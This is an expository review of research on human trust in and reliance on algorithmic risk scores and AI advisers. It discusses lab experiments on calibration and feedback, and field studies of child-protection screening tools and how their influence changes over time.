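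Both too much trust and too little can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

In Lee and See's terms, trust is well calibrated if it matches the tool's capability. It has good resolution if it changes clearly when the tool gets better or worse. It can also be specific to part of what the tool does. For example, a screener might trust the score for a family with a long history in the county's records but not for one that moved to the county last month.

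Opacity makes trust more important because people rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully. An analyst with the time and information to check every flag would hardly need to trust the score.

### Why agreement with a score reveals so little

Managers can easily count how often analysts agree with a score, but agreement is a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose a tool recommends "yes" or "no" in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Two analysts, Maria and Tom, each agree with it 90 times. Maria rejects exactly the 10 wrong recommendations. Tom rejects 9 right recommendations and only 1 wrong one.

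| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 100% | 82% |

Two other rates do separate them. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that an analyst follows, which is 0% for Maria and 90% for Tom. *Under-reliance* is the share of right recommendations that an analyst rejects, which is 0% for Maria and 10% for Tom. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance, then

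agreement = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

accuracy of decisions = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The formulas differ only in their last term. Following a wrong recommendation increases agreement, while rejecting it increases accuracy.

Tom follows 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, so he would do just as well by rejecting one in ten at random. He would do better by following them all, which would make him right 90% of the time. He may correctly believe that the tool is right nine times out of ten, in which case his trust is perfectly calibrated, but he can't use that belief to pick out the wrong ones.

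Agreement is even more misleading as a measure of trust when most flags are wrong. At the imaginary bank, 400 of the 2,390 flags are right, so a perfect analyst would agree with only 17% of them and might seem to distrust the tool. An analyst who accepted 10% of the wrong flags (over-reliance) would treat 199 honest customers as launderers, while one who rejected 10% of the right flags (under-reliance) would dismiss 40 real launderers.

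Agreement also includes cases that the analyst would have decided the same way without the tool. Experimenters therefore often ask for a decision both before and after people see the advice, so they can measure how often people switch to the tool's answer after first choosing another. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a sequence in which people first decide alone, then see the model's prediction and its confidence and may revise their answer. They then learn whether they and the model were right, and rate their trust in the model from 0 to 10.

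Because a hotline doesn't learn the outcomes of most closed referrals, it would struggle to calculate any of these rates except agreement.

### One mistake in fourteen images

People in experiments can often see a model's mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues at Indiana University used this to test whether the timing and severity of a mistake affect trust. They recruited 364 people online and asked some to act as military operators looking for security risks and others as social-media moderators protecting children from harmful images.

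Each participant saw a classifier label 14 images. Some saw no mistakes. The rest saw it flag one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point in between. The mistake was either mild or severe, as rated by 117 people in a preliminary study. Participants could see the images, so they could recognise the mistake themselves.

Participants rated their trust in the classifier once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did.

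The overall effect of severity was small. The paper reports that severity accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain, but the figure calculated from its test statistic is only about 1%. The combination of timing and severity mattered more, mainly in the military version, where trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than after no mistake. The drop in the social-media version was not statistically significant. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

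It is also uncertain whether late mistakes do more lasting damage. People who saw the mistake last rated their trust soon afterwards, while those who saw it first rated theirs after watching the classifier label 13 images correctly. Trust may have fallen just as far in both groups and then recovered in the group that saw the mistake first. One participant in that group wrote that the classifier went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

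Another experiment supports this explanation because it followed trust from one answer to the next. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* reports on 68 people who read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong, and trust fell immediately. It then recovered along a logarithmic curve, which means people regained as much trust between the first and second answers after the mistake as between the second and fourth, or the fourth and eighth. The researchers also tried three ways to speed up recovery, including confidence scores and explanations of what the system could do. None worked better than the others, although a study this small could have detected only a large difference.

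Trust can recover like this only if people can tell that the tool is right again. Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that people who lack the tool's expertise may not be able to tell. A screener can't confirm that a score of 18 is correct by looking at it, whereas anyone can see that a picture of a toy doesn't show a weapon.

#### Repeated estimates of jail time

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues used a task closer to an analyst's work. People estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. They trusted the more accurate model more. The trust they reported in it rose significantly over the 20 cases, while the trust their behaviour showed did not decline. An office that surveyed its analysts might therefore see reported trust grow without a matching change in their decisions.

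*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, compared errors early and late in a series. Freel and colleagues cite it to support the claim that people may forgive an early mistake if the model then performs reliably. That fits the recovery in trust after the wrong trivia answer, and it suggests that ratings after a final mistake were low partly because of when the researchers asked.

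### When people learn whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest tests of whether people need to learn outcomes. Its four experiments used advisers whose reliability the researchers controlled.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four rounds, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each round, the student learned the correct answer.

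In the fifth round, the model always argued against the student's original answer. The share of students who switched to its answer was:

- 95% if it had been right in all four earlier rounds;
- 80% if it had been right in two of them;
- 61% if it had been wrong every time.

The students learned from the model's record, but not nearly enough. Because they felt unsure about the last question, Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. A larger share still switched after the model had given four wrong answers in a row.

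#### Beliefs that stay where they were

Feedback may also leave people's opinion of a tool unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, re-examined an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help, split equally among grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, they gave the same number as before.

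That isn't necessarily unreasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare the answers with a rule based on Bayes' theorem. If someone starts with a belief *p* and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers, then after *c* correct and *f* wrong answers the belief should be

(*Sp* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, eight of them correct. One more correct answer should raise the belief to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. Someone who stays at 80% after a correct answer is only two points below the ideal and may have rounded.

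On average, people's stated beliefs changed about half as much as the rule recommends, but when they changed at all, they changed by almost the full recommended amount. Surprising results were more likely to produce a change. Biswas and colleagues caution that people who report the same number may still have changed their minds slightly. An office that occasionally asks its analysts how much they trust a score could likewise miss gradual changes in their opinion.

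### When nobody tells them

In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the first with 128 other students but never told them the correct answers. In the last round, 90% switched to the model's answer when the model had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong. These nearly equal rates show that the students' trust had poor resolution.

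Students whose model had always been right rated it as being wrong less often than the other students rated theirs, by a point on a seven-point scale. But the students didn't act on this impression.

The third experiment is the most useful for understanding risk scores because it included advice without reasons. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and either to talk with the model or to read a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer. The last question was one the student had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of. The model always recommended the wrong answer, so every student who switched made a mistake.

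| How the advice arrived | Gave up a correct answer when the model had always been right before | Gave up a correct answer when the model had always been wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on the model that had been right, but without feedback the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because random assignment rules out most other explanations, this is strong evidence that people don't learn how reliable a tool is just by using it repeatedly.

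The model's good record also made students easier to mislead. They had good reason to trust a model that had been right four times out of four, but two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer when the model contradicted it. An office that wants its analysts to trust an accurate score should expect the same effect in the rare cases when the score is wrong.

One-line hints misled fewer students than conversations did, 17% against 42% overall. A wrong opaque number may do less harm than a language model that argues for the same number. But arguments also gave students something to judge. When the model disagreed with students in the four earlier rounds without feedback, its arguments persuaded them of 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones. Hints persuaded them of 25% and 32%. Students who recognized a bad argument still didn't rely on the model less in the last round.

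Some earlier experiments found that people could learn about an adviser without feedback. In one from 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events with an adviser's help. Jones and colleagues note that an adviser who dated the American constitution to 1450 would reveal that he was unreliable. Analysts may sometimes get a similar clue from an absurd score, but not from a wrong score that is plausible.

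#### Trusting a model that agrees

Without feedback, people may judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 online workers who predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made 30 predictions without being told whether they or the model was right. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

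The first 20 tasks were ones people tend to feel confident about. In a preliminary study, the majority answer was right on 14 of them and wrong on 6. Lu and Yin created three versions of the model, each right on exactly 14 of the 20. They varied how often the versions agreed with the majority by changing predictions in pairs, making the model wrong on a task that most people got right and right on one that most people got wrong.

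| | Low agreement | Medium agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the majority | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct predictions | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Corrected the majority's six mistakes | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In the last ten tasks, all three versions made identical predictions about dates that people tend to feel unsure about. People who had seen the high-agreement version switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the low-agreement version, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate and competent. Greater agreement increased reliance whether the model was right or wrong.

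So people relied most on the version that shared all the majority's mistakes and least on the one that could have corrected them. This would be a serious problem in a screening office, where a score is most useful when it catches what analysts miss. If experienced screeners tend to underestimate the danger in a certain kind of family, they may come to distrust a score that rates those families correctly.

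In a second experiment by Lu and Yin, 466 people learned after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. How much they relied on the model after that depended on its accuracy, and how often it had agreed with them had no significant effect. An office that can measure its tool's accuracy could share the result with analysts, so that they have a better basis for trust than how often the tool agrees with them.

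### Too little trust or too much

Earlier researchers often asked whether people trust algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularized the term "algorithm aversion", and their work became a standard reference for the finding that people may reject a computer's advice even when they would do better to take it. By 2019, other researchers were describing the opposite, "algorithm appreciation".

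That year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked instead whether people's reliance on a risk score depends on how well it performs. Online workers used scores to predict which defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released, and how loans would turn out. Their predictions were more accurate with a score in almost every condition. But they couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in how they used it. A score can therefore improve people's predictions on average even if they can't tell when to trust it.

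More recent results show little general aversion to AI advice. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues analysed the decisions of 263 adults, who each discussed five questions with either a language model or another participant and learned the correct answer after every round. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first round, 83% of those advised by the language model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by another person.

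In the last round, 90% switched if the language model had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a language model and lose it when they see mistakes. That is mostly right, but their fairest comparison, which accounts for how often the model argued for true answers, suggests that a perfect record can also raise reliance, from 74% to 90%.

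The preference for the language model may have had little to do with its being a machine. Nobody told the participants what kind of adviser they had, although nearly all who talked to the model guessed correctly. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so people may have found its arguments fuller. A risk score has no such advantage, and the small effect of one-line hints suggests analysts may defer to it much less readily.

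### What short sessions can't show about professionals

Students and online workers have little to lose in these experiments. Lu and Yin paid participants $1.50, plus another dollar if one randomly chosen prediction was right. No manager reviewed the participants' overrides. Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, so a rating given under such conditions may measure something closer to casual confidence. A screener who wrongly closes a referral may have to live with a child's death, and could rely on a high score partly out of fear of blame.

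Professionals also know more about their cases. In all the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who felt surer of their first answer were harder to persuade. Experienced fraud analysts may therefore resist wrong scores better than students do, especially if they can call the customer. But they may resist a correct score just as firmly when they are confident in a wrong answer.

The advisers in the experiments were often unrealistically easy to tell apart. Four rounds of feedback are enough to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong. An analyst at the imaginary bank, however, may need to notice that precision has fallen from 17% to 9%. By the usual statistical standard, the analyst would have to record the outcomes of about 150 flags to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. The experiments with feedback may therefore make learning look easier than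 it is at work.

The experiments are also very short. Participants made between 5 and 30 decisions, fewer than the Allegheny hotline staff make in a day. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after people use a tool. Such measures may not reveal whether professionals gradually lose the ability to judge cases without it. An analyst could rely appropriately on an accurate score for years and still be unable to judge cases when it fails.

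An office could learn more by testing its own analysts on old cases whose outcomes it knows, after deliberately making some of the scores wrong. It would have to tell them that some scores were wrong, which might make them more careful than usual. It would also need many wrong scores. If one analyst follows 5 out of 10 wrong scores, that analyst's true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If ten analysts together follow 50 out of 100, the range for the group narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. That would be precise enough to show whether the group relies too much on the scores, but not which analysts do.

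## What happens to trust and use over months and years at work

Analysts may use the same risk score for years, but researchers have rarely tracked their trust in it over that time. Most studies rely only on office records, which can show whether decisions varied with the score but not what staff thought of it.

### The first months with a new score

Soon after Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its tool, it filmed 52 meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the 41 usable recordings, which cover 207 referrals. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a score. These teams discussed each referral and reached a view before looking up the score. The transcripts show attitudes as well as behaviour, although nobody asked the caseworkers to rate their trust.

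How a team treated a score depended mostly on whether it matched their own view. When it did, they said so and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, and the score of 8 did not help. A caseworker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score were later removed from home. Teams could have used these percentages to agree on a level of risk that warranted a visit, but nobody in the transcripts discussed them.

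When a score contradicted them, caseworkers explained it away. They said it relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking, or missed the family's present circumstances. Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so a team had good reason to investigate when a child was hurt in a fight with their mother, whatever the score. Other objections were guesses about a model the caseworkers did not understand. Because the score never takes the current report into account, a team can raise that objection to any score it dislikes, whether or not the score is right.

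Over time, this habit could make staff quite comfortable with a score that never changes their minds. Suppose a team agrees with 70 of 100 scores and finds a reason to dismiss the other 30. The team will remember 70 cases that seemed to confirm its judgement and 30 in which the tool's error seemed excusable, but it won't know how any of the 100 children fared.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that the score changed, and in both a high score made the team more cautious. In one, a team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but took the uncertainty more seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the same child.

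A statistical test found no relationship between scores and decisions, but it could easily have missed one. Within its margin of error, a score ten points higher could have gone with anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The caseworkers also knew that researchers would study the recordings. Most importantly, the transcripts come from the tool's early days, before the county updated it and moved its meetings online. Staff neither obeyed the score nor resisted it then, but the transcripts can't show whether that was still true a year later.

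### Screeners who never worked without the score

Researchers can look for longer-term effects by comparing people who learned the job before a tool arrived with people who learned it afterwards. Cheng and Chouldechova did this for 28,736 discretionary referrals to the Allegheny hotline between December 2016 and December 2019, measuring only behaviour. Of the 76 screeners, 11 had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the county introduced the AFST. Another 16 had started afterwards and handled at least 300. The remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff.

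With similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points when an experienced screener took the call and 1.1 when a newer one did. This difference is uncertain and could be almost zero or about twice as large. Newer screeners were also less inclined to investigate. At a score of 13, close to the average, they sent about six fewer families per 100 for investigation than experienced screeners with similar referrals.

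Habit is the most natural explanation. The experienced screeners had learned to decide from the phone call and the county's records, and may have kept doing so, while the newer ones encountered the score as an ordinary part of the job. Frequent use can't be the only cause, because both groups used the tool regularly. Temporary staff, who used it less often, followed it about as closely as the experienced screeners did.

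Training may have contributed too. Staff at the launch took a three-hour course on what the model was and how well it predicted. People hired later must have learned about it some other way, perhaps from colleagues who already treated it as routine. They could have followed the score more closely because that was how they learned the job, even if they trusted it no more than the earlier staff did.

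Selection is harder to rule out. The experienced group includes only people who stayed through the change, and with 11 people in one group and 16 in the other, a few individuals could account for the gap. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners. If those cases involved important facts that were missing from the model's data, the experienced screeners' decisions would follow the score less closely even if they trusted it as much as the other group did. The two groups' average scores were nearly equal, at 13.3 and 13.0, but the scores wouldn't reflect those missing facts.

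In the same study, screeners' decisions seem to have followed the score more closely over time. For referrals about Black or White children, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.2 percentage points up to July 2018, after allowing for the fault that made some scores wrong. Between February and December 2019, the increase was 1.9 percentage points per point. This may have happened because the score improved, even if screeners trusted it no more than before. The county had replaced the model in late 2018 and repaired the fault in early 2019, so the displayed score agreed better with what screeners could find in the records for themselves.

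### A score that only morning teams could see

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) make the most direct claim that a score's influence fades, in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, one for each child on each referral. They show what teams decided and whether anyone consulted the score, but not what anyone thought of it.

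Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects that were concentrated in the early months and then weakened. Teams with the score were somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals and more likely to choose the less formal of two kinds of inquiry.

#### How the comparison works

According to its abstract, the study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the gap between two groups before a change with the gap afterwards. Suppose morning teams investigated 45% of referrals before the tool arrived and 42% afterwards, while afternoon teams investigated 40% in both periods. The gap shrank from five percentage points to two, so the tool's estimated effect is a fall of three points.

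This calculation requires knowing which session handled each referral before the tool arrived, and the county's time stamps were too unreliable to establish that. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. Nobody can determine from these data how much of that gap existed before the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan concede in their discussion of limitations that the time stamps made a difference-in-differences estimate impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

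The main estimates also rest on either 6,845 or about 22,800 records, far fewer than the headline number, and they conflict. In a simple comparison of 12,243 records, teams investigated 46% of referrals when they had used the score and 39% when they had not. But in a regression on the 6,845 records, using the score was associated with an investigation rate about six percentage points lower. A third analysis was based on whether the score was available, whether or not anyone used it. Its clearest result was a rise in investigations of high-risk referrals relative to the lowest-risk ones, yet according to the abstract, the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals.

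#### Whether the effects faded

The paper does not estimate the fading, and none of its tables compares the first months with later ones. Haim and Vaithianathan could have made that comparison, because they knew which session handled each referral once the tool was in use. Their chart of decisions over time shows no obvious change when the tool was introduced.

With every control included, the third analysis found that having the score available reduced investigations of the lowest-risk referrals by 3.7 percentage points, an estimate small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the data into two equal periods might not have shown whether this effect faded, because even a drop from seven points to zero could have been due to chance. The claim that it faded is therefore plausible but not established.

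Vaithianathan also has a stake in the subject. She helped build the AFST under contract and works at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the similar tool in Douglas County. Developers have an interest in finding that such tools work, so a report of weak effects may seem more credible when a developer makes it. But the paper also argues that the model predicts removals better than staff do, and suggests that agencies consider stronger rules to make staff use it. A developer might well prefer to conclude that staff neglect a good tool rather than that the tool adds little.

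### Where a score's influence lasted

Better evidence on change over several years comes from Allegheny County, but it concerns racial disparities and measures use of the score only indirectly. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the county adopted the AFST, staff investigated referrals involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Afterward, the gap was about three points narrower on average.

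In the yearly figures, the gap fell sharply when the tool arrived, then rebounded. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, however, it narrowed from about nine points to about three and stayed narrower. Most of these referrals came under the high-risk protocol, whose default is to investigate. For most other referrals, staff were free to use the score or ignore it.

This pattern suggests that a score loses influence unless a rule makes ignoring it take effort. The evidence is indirect, because a racial gap can change for reasons unrelated to the score, and the yearly estimates are imprecise. To compare years, Rittenhouse and colleagues had to sort old referrals by a later version of the model, so some referrals they classed as high-risk had been shown with lower scores at the time. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the AFST.

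Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores influenced felony sentences in Virginia but that judges used the scores less over time, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *Man and machine* (2026) cites the same result as evidence against the fear that judges come to rely on such scores as a shortcut, and calls for more long-term studies of overrides.

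People can use a score less without distrusting it. The Virginia judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences despite high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still regard youth as a reason for mercy.

### Following a score because someone is counting

An office can also make people follow a score they don't believe. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". The Allegheny staff who followed high scores against their own judgement did so because managers reviewed their overrides.

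A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a flagged family is safe with probability *p*, in the screener's opinion. Overriding the flag spares a safe family a needless visit, which the screener values at *B*. If the family turns out to be dangerous, the override has a cost *L*, which includes the harm to the child and the blame that follows. Monitoring adds a cost *m* to every override, right or wrong, such as a form to fill in or an awkward conversation with a manager. The screener will override only if

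*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *m*, which is the same as *p* > (*L* + *m*) ÷ (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 4, a screener whom nobody monitors will override the flag when more than 80% sure that the family is safe. If monitoring adds a penalty *m* of 0.5 for overriding, the screener has to be more than 90% sure. Someone who is 85% sure would therefore override the flag when unmonitored but follow it when monitored, with the same opinion of the score. If *m* is as large as *B*, the screener will never override, however sure they are that the family is safe.

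Staff may override the tool less often after such reviews begin, whether or not they have come to trust it. A manager therefore can't tell from the records whether trust has grown. Most of the studies in child protection have the same limitation, because they measure only how closely decisions follow the score.

Screeners are also more likely to be blamed for overriding a high score than for following one. If a screener overrides a 19 and the child is later hurt, the file shows that a person set the warning aside, but no one is likely to ask why a screener followed a 19 when the family was safe. A cautious employee in an office like this will follow more and more high scores, even after concluding that many of them are wrong.

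Override rates can mislead in other ways. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a framework for monitoring AI systems that experts use, points out that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely. They may therefore find more to object to and override more outputs in those cases, even if the outputs are no worse than the rest. Experts are also more likely to override an output if they see a warning that it may be unreliable, whether or not the warning is right. For these reasons, the framework uses later outcomes as its main test. This is sensible where outcomes are available, but a hotline would lack them for most of the referrals it closes.

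There is a good case for making scores somewhat harder to ignore. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams should investigate every high-risk referral unless they give reasons not to, because a score that staff can freely ignore may soon make no difference. The lasting change among Allegheny's high-risk referrals supports their suggestion. Such a rule need not force staff to follow the score, since supervisors there still routinely overrode the protocol.

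Making overrides harder will improve decisions if it stops careless overrides, but will make them worse if it stops an analyst who has just learned something relevant by telephoning the grandmother. An office can't tell which is happening by counting overrides. It would have to read a sample of cases, including some in which the analyst followed the score, and ask staff in confidence how often they had gone against their own judgement.

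### Why a score's influence might fade

If influence does fade in some offices, the reason matters, because each explanation calls for a different response.

Staff may have *learned to distrust* the score after seeing it go wrong. Or they may have *returned to routine*, still looking the score up but working as they always had. They may also have *absorbed* the patterns behind it. A screener who has seen the score rise with every earlier referral may begin to give a family's history more weight unprompted, and would then learn nothing new from the score. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff either absorbed the score's predictions or came to disregard it, but do not say that staff disregarded it because of its mistakes. They add that the model may have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic.

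Their county could have separated absorption from the other two, as long as staff served in both morning and afternoon sessions. The following figures are invented.

| Share of low-risk referrals investigated | Morning teams (score available) | Afternoon teams (no score) |
|---|---|---|
| First months with the tool | 30% | 40% |
| Later, if staff distrust or disregard the score | 40% | 40% |
| Later, if staff have absorbed its lessons | 30% | 30% |

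The gap between the sessions disappears in both of the later rows, so anyone estimating the tool's effect from that gap would conclude that it no longer had any. In the last row, however, the tool has permanently changed how the whole office works. To tell distrust from routine, the county would have to ask staff what they thought, or remind them to consider the score and see whether its influence returned.

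Absorption seems unlikely in that county. Staff there screen referrals several times a month as a side duty, and a team discusses at most four referrals in its one-hour session. Someone who attended three sessions a month, half of them in the morning, would see about six scores a month. In defending their comparison, Haim and Vaithianathan also say that staff were unlikely to have learned much from so little contact with the tool. Absorption is more plausible in Allegheny County, where full-time screeners became good at guessing the score before they ran the tool.

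The difficulty with learned distrust is that staff rarely hear how cases turn out, so they would have to base their distrust on disagreements with the score rather than on its proven mistakes. They also consulted the score more often over time, which Haim and Vaithianathan take as a sign of growing trust. People sometimes consult a tool they distrust because a manager expects it, but rising use is at least some evidence that staff had not given up on the score.

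A return to routine fits the evidence best. The Douglas County teams looked at the score only after making up their minds, and an extra step like that can easily become a formality. A return to routine would also explain why the change in Allegheny lasted mainly where the protocol required someone to stop and act. But this is an inference from three different counties, and nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

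#### Explanations that don't involve opinions

Use can also change while everyone's opinion of the tool stays the same. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out several mathematical models of how a judge might respond to repeated predictions. In one, the judge has a limited capacity to act on "high risk" results. Similarly, a hotline with enough investigators for 30 visits a week can visit every family in a week with 20 high scores, but must leave out at least 15 in a week with 45. In a busy year, decisions would follow the score less closely even if staff believed every score.

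In another of these models, judges respond to predictions only if they see them often enough. A judge will respond in the next case if the share of earlier cases that came with a prediction is greater than τ, the threshold for forming the habit. If τ is one half, a judge who had predictions in six of the first ten cases will respond in the eleventh, but one who had them in only four will not. These are assumptions about behaviour, not findings, but they raise the concern that a trial showing the score in only half of all cases may underestimate its effect in an office that displays it every time.

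The way a score influences decisions can also change. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the tool changed which children teams chose to visit, but someone who tracked only agreement between decisions and scores would have concluded that teams ignored it.

#### The opposite prediction

The working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that reliance on algorithms grows. It uses national child-protection data from 2010 to 2023 to compare places before and after they adopted screening algorithms. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that ended in an official finding of maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to hurried workers defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation and ceasing to analyse cases themselves.

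That is possible, but national records can't show whether a particular worker followed a score, and other changes could have reduced such findings. Allegheny County's figures suggest the opposite. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that after the county adopted the AFST, investigations without any confirmed allegation fell from 25% to 20% of discretionary referrals involving Black children, and from 22% to 18% of those involving White children. The Douglas County caseworkers don't fit the description either, since they consistently defended their own views, although they had only just received the tool. Deference might develop in understaffed offices where one person decides alone, but not where a team has to discuss each case.

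### Trust and skill in other workplaces

Studies that ask professionals directly about trust tend to be short or to depend on memory. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic, conducted over two days while they tried out a model on invented patient records. The model estimated which of four treatments suited a patient. Trust seemed to develop in stages. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the output, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided when they would rely on it. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as preparing for an interview with the patient, and wanted continuing evidence of how well the model performed. These stages describe a first encounter, and trust might have developed differently over a year of real patients.

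Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper covered longer periods in a 2022 study by asking people in intelligence work to recall incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most common causes were the system's performance and whether people could understand it, but most incidents had more than one cause, and how other people dealt with the system also mattered. People remember dramatic events more readily, so a study like this would tend to miss a gradual loss of trust.

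In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Ronal Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts worked at a security-operations centre, where staff monitor computer networks for attacks. Some moved from occasional experiments to regular use. They mostly asked the model to interpret technical data or improve their writing, and made the decisions about threats themselves. The logs record only behaviour, but the analysts could have ignored the model, so their continued use is better evidence that they found it helpful than agreement with a score that managers monitor would be.

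#### Losing the ability to work without the tool

Regular use may also change how well people work without the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After the doctors' centres began using AI to spot these growths, the doctors found at least one in about 22% of the examinations they did without AI, down from about 28% before.

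The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after. A few months of data also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice. Finding a growth on a screen depends on sustained visual attention in a way that reading a family's file does not.

The Allegheny hotline offers a partial comparison, because its newer screeners had never done the job without a score. If the tool had kept them from learning to judge cases themselves, they should have been worse than experienced screeners at noticing when a fault made the score too low, but they were not. Among referrals outside the mandatory group, experienced screeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, and newer ones about 15. However,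 the newer screeners had worked there for less than two years, and they still had to take the call and enter the report's details before the software showed a score.
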